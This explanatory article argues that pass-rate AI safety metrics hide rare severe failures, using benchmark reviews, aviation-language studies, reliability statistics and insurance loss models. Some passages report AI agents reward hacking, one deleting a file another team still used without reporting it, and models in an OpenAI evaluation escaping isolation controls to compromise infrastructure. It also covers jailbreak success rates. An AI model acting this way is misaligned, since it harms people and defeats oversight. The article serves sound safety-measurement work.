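# Why pass-rate safety metrics can hide rare severe failures in AI systems

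## How AI safety tests are reduced to a pass rate

AI safety tests check whether an AI system does things that its developers or the public do not want it to do, such as helping someone build a weapon or cheating on a task. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks that testers run in the same way on many systems. The result is usually a pass rate, the share of trials in which the system avoids the failure being tested for. A 99% pass rate means one failure in a hundred trials, but it does not measure how bad that failure was. Insurers and banks, which have measured losses for much longer, consider how often losses occur separately from how large they are.

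### From prompt to percentage

The Anthropic Red Team benchmark shows how a model's responses to prompts become a published number. Its 995 prompts, according to AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a Stanford lab's catalogue of benchmark data, come from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke a model into harmful answers. The tester sends each prompt to the model, and a second AI model, a safety classifier, judges the response safe or unsafe. The catalogue also keeps the classifier's intermediate ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lab lists results for 81 models.

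Suppose the classifier marks 12 of one model's 995 responses unsafe. The pass rate is 983 divided by 995, or 98.8%. When the trials are attacks, testers usually publish the attack success rate instead, which is the share of trials in which the attack works. Here it is 1.2%.

Software can now do nearly all of this work. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a platform that turns a plain-language safety policy into adversarial prompts and has an AI rater score the responses. Contreras checked the rater against human judgments. The mean safety scores of 20 commercial models across ten areas of risk ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%.

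With agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, a trial is one run of a task, and the verdict is harder to reach. Testers look for failures such as reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. Somebody has to decide whether the agent cheated, and Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni plants detectable hacks in the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent has used one, which makes the verdict more trustworthy but still leaves it as a yes or no.

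### Frequency, severity and the tail

Frequency is the number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures can occur, measured in units such as queries, tasks or hours. Testers choose the exposure in a benchmark, but in deployment it depends on what users do. A 1% failure rate per task means about one failure in a test of 100 tasks and about 10,000 in a million real tasks, if the real tasks resemble those in the test, which is often a large assumption.

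Severity is how much harm a failure does, measured in money or on a stated scale. The project Reward Hacking in the Wild, for example, rates each incident on a four-level scale. Its site, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, holds 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents negligible (no real damage), 38.1% minor (a recoverable loss), 17.1% significant (a real cost to recover) and 3.4% severe (irreversible or critical harm). Nobody has verified the reports, and people choose what to post, so these shares can't be used to estimate how agents behave in general.

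Severity can vary from one failure to the next. If an agent that handles invoices fails 100 times in 10,000 tasks, its pass rate is 99%. Ninety of those failures might cost $100 each, nine might cost $1,000 each, and one might cost $1 million.

The mean is the total cost divided by the number of failures. Here it is $10,180, though no single failure cost close to that. A quantile is the value that a given share of cases do not exceed. The 0.5 quantile, or median, is $100, and the 0.99 quantile is $1,000. The tail is the part of the distribution above a high threshold. If the threshold is $1,000, the tail holds one failure, which accounts for 98% of the money lost.

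### What 210 benchmarks measure

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined how far the field relies on yes-or-no verdicts. For a scoping review, which maps a field without pooling its results, they coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand. They recorded which risks each benchmark covers, how it quantifies them, and how its designers connect the measurement to real-world harm. To assess quantification, they used a safety engineering framework that splits risk into the probability of a violation and the severity of its consequences.

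Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) use a binary proportion as their main or only metric, such as the share of outputs that are biased or harmful, or the share of attacks that succeed. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. For 14 of those, the designers justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The levels in the other 22 are based on the designers' own judgment or a language model's labels, or have no stated justification.

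Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their exact counts as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements", which is fair for hand coding. Their main finding would hold even if they had missed half of the benchmarks with severity levels, because the true number would then be 72, still only about a third of the sample. The counts of 166 and 36 may also overlap, since a benchmark can grade harm and still report a simple proportion as its headline result.

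Yu and colleagues also object that benchmark designers often present a failure rate as the probability of unsafe behavior, usually without a confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data). They prefer to call it an observed frequency, because it measures how well a model resists one particular set of prompts. To better estimate real risk, they combine such rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is and, in one example, how much damage a failure would do.

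A single figure can also cover very different harms. For example, the designers of HarmBench, a widely used set of attacks, average one attack success rate over quite different kinds of harmful request. There is some movement towards grading. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

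### Two public measures from December 2026

The review covers benchmarks from research papers. Two newer public measures come from companies that test AI models and publish comparisons.

The first is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company that writes its own benchmarks and runs new models on them. The figures below, where lower is better, are for two models from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

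| Benchmark | What the percentage is | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse safeguards | Chance that a jailbreak gets past the safeguards within one attempt | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Biological misuse safeguards | Chance that a jailbreak gets past the safeguards within one attempt | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Reward hacking | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% | 8.0% |

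Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models. Each attempt in these competitions is a single user message, and one tally lists 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. A rate per message is not comparable to a rate per agent run, even when both are small percentages.

The reward-hacking test counts a wide range of conduct as cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. In Gray Swan's average, that run counts the same as any other cheating run in its scenario, including one that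 harmed nobody.

The tracker's main page shows severity only by topic. Gray Swan divides its risk areas into catastrophic risks (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and general risks such as bias and data protection. Reward hacking falls under loss of control, so the deleted file is in a catastrophic category. The category reflects how bad this type of behavior could become, but the percentages beside it don't measure the severity of the observed failures.

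The second measure is a safety index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index draws on five evaluations, four public and one the firm's own. The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the compliance rate, which is the percentage of harmless requests that it answers. The refusal rate gets more weight, but the firm includes the compliance rate because a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate and be useless.

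Here too, the choice of topics reflects severity. Artificial Analysis restricted the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns, in areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. Its refusal rate counts each harmful request as either refused or not, regardless of whether a bad answer would have been mildly useful to an attacker or enough to carry out an attack. The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs openly downloadable models locally without separate safety filters, so some of the proprietary models' refusals may come from a filter around the model.

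### The case for pass rates

Testers have good reasons to use pass-or-fail scoring. A yes-or-no question is easy to put to a judge, and Yu and colleagues concede that binary scoring makes a benchmark easier to run. To grade severity, the judge would have to determine what would have happened next, which is often impossible to know inside a test. Efroni's planted hacks work because the question is so narrow. A program can detect whether an agent used the hack, but it could not easily estimate how much the same conduct would have harmed a real company.

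Pass rates also make systems comparable. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued in *HELM Safety* that safety testing badly needed this. They cited a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and evaluators had used only 12 on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. They ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models and published the results. The collection has since grown. One of its tests, XSTest, checks whether models refuse harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, and AIMS's *XSTest* lists 36,450 responses to it, from 81 models answering the same 450 prompts. Each response is scored 1 or 0. The original study used a four-level scale with two human annotators and an AI judge, which is more informative but takes much more work.

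Anyone with the prompts, the model and the judge can repeat such a test. But Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data, which is sensible but also stops outsiders from rerunning the tests.

The statistical argument does not seem to depend on any particular benchmark. Each trial is scored 0 or 1, so no single trial can move the result far. If a system's true failure rate is *p* and the tester runs *n* independent trials, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured rate) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true rate of 5% and 1,000 trials, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, and most repeats of the test would give a rate between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%.

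The average cost per failure is much less stable than the pass rate. Removing the million-dollar failure from the invoice agent's results lowers the average from $10,180 to $182, but raises the pass rate only from 99% to 99.01%. The pass rate is therefore the better choice for a tester who wants similar results from one week to the next. It is still very uncertain when the test is small. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for the reward-hacking rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which was measured at 4.1%.

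Some research questions can be answered by counting failures, with little need to rate their severity. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents start cheating after they see other agents cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

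Cheating can also do serious damage outside the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls isolating them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was that agents tried to look up solutions online. It adds that most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites.

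## Two ways a pass rate hides a severe failure

A pass rate can hide a severe failure that testers saw, because it counts every failure equally. It can also hide one they never saw, because the test was too small to reveal it. Grading failures by severity fixes the first problem but not the second, since testers can't grade a failure that never appeared.

### Three systems with misleading pass rates

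Three hypothetical AI agents do the same kind of office work. A and B each fail 1% of tasks, and C fails 2%. Every failure by A or C costs $100. Of every 100 failures by B, 99 cost $100 each and one costs $1 million.

| System | Pass rate | Average cost of a failure | Expected loss per task | Expected loss in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | $100 | $1 | $1 million |
| B | 99% | $10,099 | $100.99 | $101 million |
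| C | 98% | $100 | $2 | $2 million |

The expected loss per task is the failure rate multiplied by the average cost of a failure. For B, the average failure costs 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,099, so at a 1% failure rate the expected loss is about $101 per task.

A buyer who looked only at pass rates would see no difference between A and B, and would choose B over C even though B costs about 50 times as much as C. C could fail every task and still cost slightly less than B. More testing would not correct the ranking, because A and B would both still have a pass rate of 99% after a billion trials.

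### Wrong runways and missing callsigns

Air traffic control is a useful setting for studying this problem because some misunderstandings of an instruction are much more dangerous than others. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on messages between controllers and pilots. The team, led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, presented the study in October 2026 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

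In the main test, eight models had to pick out the actions and details in 500 real radio messages, which five controllers had labeled by hand. The usual score for such a task, F1, combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found, and it weights every kind of item equally. To get a score that reflects danger, the team asked 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of item. The resulting weights include 1.0 for a runway, an altitude or a callsign (the aircraft's name on the radio), 0.8 for a heading and 0.4 for a radio frequency.

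The new score is a weighted geometric mean, so a few correct minor details cannot make up for a missing vital one. Each item the model finds counts as 1, and each one it misses counts as 0.00001. If the model misses one item with a share *q* of the total weight, the score is 0.00001 raised to the power *q*. In one message, an Air Malta flight is told to turn to a heading and then contact the tower on a given frequency. Missing the frequency, which has a sixth of the weight, gives a score of about 0.15. Missing the heading, which has a third, gives about 0.02. An ordinary weighted average would give 0.83 and 0.67.

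GPT-5.4 did best, with 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the new score. The gap between the two scores is clearer in single messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 got most of an instruction to climb right but missed the callsign, so the order applied to no particular aircraft. That message scored 0.889 on F1 and 0.010 on the new score.

In *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, a news report on the study, Voss (2026) describes models that got a runway number or an altitude wrong despite a perfect semantic score of 1.0. This could happen if the score covers only part of the message. A model that recognizes a message as a landing clearance has identified the action correctly, even if it gives the wrong runway. The four examples the study compares are a little less extreme, with F1 scores from 0.73 to 0.91.

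The drop from 0.737 to 0.541 is not strong evidence on its own, because the scores are on different scales. The constant 0.00001 is also somewhat arbitrary. If it were 0.001, the message with the missing callsign would score 0.06 instead of 0.01, although Chang and colleagues report that varying the constant did not change the ranking of the models. A comparison with human judgment is more convincing. Controllers rated how well 200 model outputs preserved the meaning of the instruction, and their ratings correlated more strongly with the new score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

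The clearest parallel to systems B and C is a further test on 1,000 pilot readbacks, in which the pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. The team planted errors in 700 of them and asked models whether each readback was correct and, if not, how dangerous the error was. A table of pass rates would put GPT-4o mini slightly ahead of Qwen-Plus, because it got 79.4% of the yes-or-no answers right, compared with 77.8%. But GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of all cases, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus.

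Training can reduce the problem. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which reached 0.515 on the new score with ordinary training and 0.686 with training that gave extra weight to the critical items. Neither test shows how often dangerous errors happen in real traffic, because the readback set was built with 100 examples of each of ten types, and the weights reflect controllers' opinions about severity, not the probability of an accident.

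An earlier study by much of the same group, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), tested models on 1,000 messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. Only 68 of the 4,779 labeled items were runways, so if every item counted equally, a model could miss every runway and lose just 1.4% of its score. Several models got fewer than about a fifth of the runways right, including Qwen-Plus, whose overall F1 was 0.64.

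### When a yes-or-no measure is enough

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) argues that people in many fields confuse the probability of an event with the resulting gain or loss. He describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet that it will fall. The trader thinks a fall is less likely but could be very large, so the bet makes money on average. The trader's manager mistakes this for a contradiction.

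Suppose a loss counts as an event if it reaches a threshold *K*. Taleb objects to the shortcut of calculating expected loss by multiplying *K* by the probability of reaching it. The correct calculation multiplies each possible loss of *K* or more by its own probability and adds the results. For system B with a threshold of $100, the shortcut gives 1% of $100, or $1, while the correct figure is $100.99. For system A, both methods give $1.

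Taleb also shows that as the threshold rises, the ratio of the correct figure to the shortcut approaches 1 if the tail is thin and 1/(1 − ξ) if it is heavy, where ξ is the tail index, which describes how slowly the tail falls. The correct figure approaches twice the shortcut when ξ is 0.5 and ten times the shortcut when ξ is 0.9. When ξ reaches 1, the expected loss is infinite.

The same result shows that the shortcut is exactly right if, and only if, the harm is constant above the threshold. System A and casino bets meet that condition. Taleb accepts that some other questions are also binary, such as whether a patient will survive for a stated period. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) describe binary measures as largely immune to model errors and extreme surprises, both of which can ruin an estimate of an open-ended loss.

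Another argument for yes-or-no measures is that some events are intolerable whatever their size. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system over 30 years. A regulator can set this limit without estimating how many people each crash would kill.

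One answer to this, in Taleb's paper, is that there is no typical disaster under heavy tails. He compares treating "disaster" as a single event to selling health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill". That seems right for an insurer, or for a company deciding how much to spend on prevention, but the argument is weaker when the aim is to prevent every disaster.

For system B, a yes-or-no measure would work quite well if the tester counted only tasks that lose $1 million. The rate would be one in 10,000, and multiplying it by $1 million gives $100 per task, nearly all of the true expected loss. But few tests are large enough to measure a rate that low.

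### Too few trials

If the trials are independent, 1,000 trials have about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of B's million-dollar failures. A million tasks in actual use would produce about 100 of these failures.

Even if a 1,000-trial test recorded the cost of each failure, its estimate would not be close to B's true loss of $101 per task. About nine times in ten, the test would include no severe failures, and B's measured loss would be around $1 per task, the same as A's. If the test included one severe failure, the measured loss would be about $1,001 per task, ten times too high.

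A clean test does still put a limit on how common a severe failure can be. If the failure has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. So:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which leaves *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

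After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 0.3%, which is 30 times B's real rate of severe failure. That bound is compatible with as many as 3,000 losses of a million dollars each in a million tasks. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. If one trial ends in a severe failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to support a bound of one in a million.

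Running three million trials is possible for short prompts, since Gray Swan's competitions drew more attempts than that, though against several models. It is much harder for agents. If a long task costs $1 to run and judge once, three million runs cost $3 million.

### Dependent trials and unrepresentative tests

Trials are often not independent. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each and sees no severe failure in three million trials. If the prompt alone determines whether the system fails, the repeats add nothing, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000 instead of 3/3,000,000. Repeats add information when the model's answers to the same prompt vary, but the tester can't assume that each one counts as a new trial. Similar prompts cause the same problem, because 50 versions of one jailbreak are closer to one attack than to 50.

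The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose B's million-dollar failures happen only when it handles payments in a foreign currency. If such payments make up 1% of the test and 10% of real work, severe failures will be ten times as common in use as in the test. If the test has no such payments, running more trials will not reveal the failures.

Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software. They argue that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and note that operating systems are much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes similar conditions in its 2026 article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. For any statistical bound for robots, drones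 and autonomous vessels to hold, the simulator or physical test must reflect the real system well enough, and the assumed operating conditions must be appropriate.

Changing the system creates a further problem, because a fix for one fault may introduce a new and worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time again. The same reasoning applies to a model that its developer updates every few weeks, since even millions of trials without a failure on the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

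### Earlier limits in software and driverless cars

By the early 1990s, the software engineers Littlewood and Strigini had worked out what a failure-free run implies for an observer with no prior opinion about a program. If the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so there is an even chance of another *t*₀ hours without a failure. To support a median time to failure of a billion hours, the observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, someone who knows only that system B had no severe failure in 1,000 trials should put the chance of no severe failure in the next million at about 0.1%.

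Real programs contain very rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long engineers would have to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli assumed the probability of failure stays the same for every input. If it changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage, which takes even longer.

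Butler and Finelli found one theoretical exception. A system that receives only one input a month in use, but can be tested at ten inputs a second, would need 16 days of testing. Some AI systems are closer to this exception than to a flight computer, because testers can run thousands of copies in parallel and faster than real time. But testers also have to check each answer, which Butler and Finelli point out often takes longer than producing it.

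For driverless cars, exposure is the distance driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, whose fatality rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If no deaths occurred during the test, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles to show this with 95% confidence, as the rule of three predicts. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If deaths did occur at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

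Less serious outcomes are much easier to test for. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches that rate. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. That record was not enough to show whether the cars were better or worse than people at avoiding injuries and deaths, according to an earlier analysis that Kalra and Paddock cite.

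These calculations leave out everything that engineers know about a system before the test begins. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, criticizes Kalra and Paddock for this, since any developer of a car would take many precautions that give some confidence in it. It describes later research that combines this confidence with the miles driven, but adds that strong claims remain hard to prove. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly concluded that engineers who want to claim a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially have to believe the claim before they start.

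## How insurers model how often losses occur and how large they are

Insurers must price losses that are too rare to appear in most customers' records. They estimate frequency and severity separately, then combine the two into a distribution of total loss. The same method can turn an AI system's failure rate into an expected loss, given the exposure and the severity of the failures.

### The frequency-severity model

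Let *N* be the number of losses in a year, and let *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on be their sizes. The total loss is:

*L* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … (*N* terms)

*GEMAct* (2023), a paper on software for insurance calculations, makes the usual assumptions that loss sizes are independent draws from one distribution and do not depend on the number of losses, *N*. A year with many losses is then more likely to include a large one, but each loss is no more likely to be large than in any other year.

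Most people start by modeling the number of losses with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate, λ. Real counts often vary more than this distribution predicts. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions and finds the Poisson distribution hard to defend because people use these services in bursts. A common replacement is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is larger than its mean.

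If exactly *n* losses occur, the expected total is *n*E[*X*], where E means the expected value. Averaging over the possible values of *n* gives E[*N*]E[*X*], so with a Poisson count:

E[*L*] = λE[*X*]

The total varies from year to year because the number of losses varies and so do their sizes. Each adds a term to the variance:

Var[*L*] = E[*N*]Var[*X*] + Var[*N*]E[*X*]²

For a Poisson count, E[*N*] and Var[*N*] both equal λ. Since Var[*X*] + E[*X*]² is the same as E[*X*²], the formula becomes:

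Var[*L*] = λE[*X*²]

This formula squares each loss, so a $1 million loss adds a million times as much to the variance as a $1,000 loss, but only a thousand times as much to the mean. Both formulas apply only when the averages in them are finite, which is not the case for the most extreme severity distributions.

### An example with rare large losses

Suppose a company's AI agents cause ten losses a year on average. Ninety-nine in a hundred cost $1,000, and one in a hundred costs $1 million. The average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, so the expected total is $109,900 a year. The standard deviation of the annual total is about $316,000.

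The large losses follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.1 a year, so the chance of a year without one is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. A year without a large loss usually costs around $10,000, and a year with one costs at least $1 million. The mean annual cost of about $110,000 is the right basis for a premium, but hardly any year will come close to it.

Even a long record can mislead. If large losses occur once every ten years on average, the chance of ten years without one is e^(−1), or 37%. An insurer that set its price from those ten years would charge about a tenth of the policy's average cost.

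### Why insurers fit the two parts separately

Modeling frequency and severity separately lets an insurer use data on individual losses instead of fitting one distribution to annual totals. Over ten years, an insurer with about ten losses a year would have about 100 losses from which to estimate severity, but only ten annual totals. Actuaries also learn the parts separately, and *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook, has different chapters on frequency, severity and total loss.

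The more practical reason to model frequency and severity separately is that different things change them. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues explain this for banks in *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk* (2011). A growing bank should expect more losses, while inflation makes each loss larger. If the bank raises the threshold above which it records a loss, it can work out how many fewer losses its records will contain. None of these adjustments is easy to make to a distribution of annual totals.

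With AI, the frequency and severity of losses may be moving in opposite directions. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. That works out to a fall of about 80% in incidents per unit of use over the period. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more costly. Neither trend could be seen from a single figure for total losses. They warn, however, that the incident data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

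### Deductibles, limits and layers

An insurance policy rarely covers the whole of every loss. The deductible, *d*, is the amount the customer pays first, and the limit, *c*, is the most the insurer will pay after that. For a loss of size *X*, the insurer pays:

min(max(*X* − *d*, 0), *c*)

Deductibles and limits divide the severity distribution into layers that different parties can take on. The company in the example might have a policy with a $5,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit, then buy a second policy for the part of each loss above what the first policy covers.

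| Who pays | Part of each loss | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| The company | First $5,000 | $10,400 |
| First insurer | Next $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Second insurer | Next $495,000 | $49,500 |

The three costs add up to the same $109,900, but the company pays for all the small losses, and each insurer expects a claim only about once in ten years. An ordinary pass rate, which mostly reflects the small losses, would therefore be of little use to the insurers.

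### From a refusal rate to real use

Applying the model to AI first requires choosing a unit of exposure. Insurers commonly use a customer's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues consider this crude because one company might use AI to summarize a few internal documents while another of the same size runs many AI customer-service agents. They would rather measure usage directly, for example by counting calls to a model.

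The next step is to correct the test's failure rate for how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues, whose review of 210 benchmarks also proposes better measures, use a simple formula:

frequency per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They apply it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Their summary table contains errors. It lists a frequency of 1.15% for violence and extremism, which is impossible because only 0.79% of all queries are of that kind. It also lists a frequency of 0.12% for sexual content, but the refusal rate and share printed beside it give 0.90%.

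A fuller table in the same paper, covering 20 models, shows what happened. The summary swaps the refusal rates of the two categories, and their results as well, but leaves the shares in the right rows. The corrected figures are:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
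| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The correction changes which category is most frequent, but Yu and colleagues' main point still holds. The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, while the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000.

These are still rough estimates. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical. The formula also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's prompts, though those prompts may be much more blatant. AIR 2024 gives ambiguous responses a middle score that does not count as a refusal, so some of the "unrefused" requests may not have produced a harmful answer.

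The frequencies do not measure severity either. If the average failure on self-harm does more than about 1,000 times as much damage as one on sexual content, self-harm failures are the larger risk even though they are the rarest.

Yu and colleagues include severity and exposure in a separate test of how models respond to teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. But they estimate that American teenagers have about 46,200 such conversations a month with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 2,300 with Claude Sonnet 5. After weighting for severity and for how inadequate the responses were, they estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. This figure depends on assumed market shares and usage, and is not a count of actual injuries.

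### From a failure rate to a liability

Their second calculation estimates how many dollars a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users might pay each year because users trick GPT-4 Turbo into reproducing copyrighted material.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | Ten per user per day |
| Share that are relevant attacks | About 1% | Share of WildChat queries that use known jailbreaks |
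| Share of attacks that succeed | 0.6% | HarmBench tests on copyright |
| Share of infringements that lead to payment | About 0.2% | 3,944 federal lawsuits a year against roughly 2 million takedown notices |
| Cost of each | $31,591 | 202 American damages awards from 2011 to 2020 |

Yu and colleagues round every factor to a power of ten or half of one, and estimate a liability of about $10,000 a year. Without the rounding, the first four factors give 219 infringing answers and 0.44 paid claims a year, and the liability is about $14,000.

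The severity figure is a bigger problem than the rounding. Calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, but Yu and colleagues averaged the awards' logarithms and converted the result back into dollars, which gives the geometric mean. They describe the result as baseline exposure under typical conditions, and $31,591 is a reasonable figure for a typical award. It is too low for an expected value because taking logarithms reduces the influence of the largest awards.

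The size of the gap depends on how spread out the awards are. Yu and colleagues give $345 and $2.9 million as the points two standard deviations below and above the mean on a log scale. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.98 in base-10 logarithms, or σ = 2.26 in natural logarithms. If the awards are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, then:

arithmetic mean = geometric mean × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $31,591 × 12.8 ≈ $405,000

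The expected liability then rises from $14,000 to nearly $180,000 a year, although the model's failure rate stays the same. The lognormal assumption might be wrong, especially for the largest awards, but averaging the 202 awards directly would avoid the need for it.

Other factors are just as uncertain. Yu and colleagues had no data on how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they counted all of them, which probably makes the estimate too high. They also note that people can ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak, and omitting those requests would make the estimate too low. The calculation also treats every lawsuit as ending in an award. It is mainly useful for showing which numbers matter, and here the choice of average affects the estimate more than a tenfold improvement in the model's failure rate.

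### Pricing AI agents without a claims history

Insurers that sell cover for AI agents have few past claims to work from. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that sets standards for insuring AI agents, propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments account for the system's design, its sector, and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. The proposal would estimate severity from similar incidents that did not involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text, for example, creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. It would estimate probability from tests that simulate the agent's real work.

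They argue that tests have an advantage over claims data even when claims exist. Two agents built on the same model can have very different safeguards, which an industry average would not show. Agents also change so quickly that claims data may describe systems nobody uses any more.

Trout and colleagues also want to use red teaming to find the worst losses an agent could cause, and argue that an agent that resists sustained attack has a shorter tail of losses. That seems too optimistic for rare failures, because red teaming is better at showing that a severe loss is possible than at ruling one out. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent attacks that all fail are still compatible with a success rate as high as 0.3%, and real attackers may try something the testers did not.

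Researchers have also tried pricing insurance for agents from their traces, the logs of every action an agent takes. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) score each action for features such as whether it can be undone and how much it could affect. They combine the scores with the value of the customer's assets to estimate the chance and size of a claim, then apply the deductible and limit.

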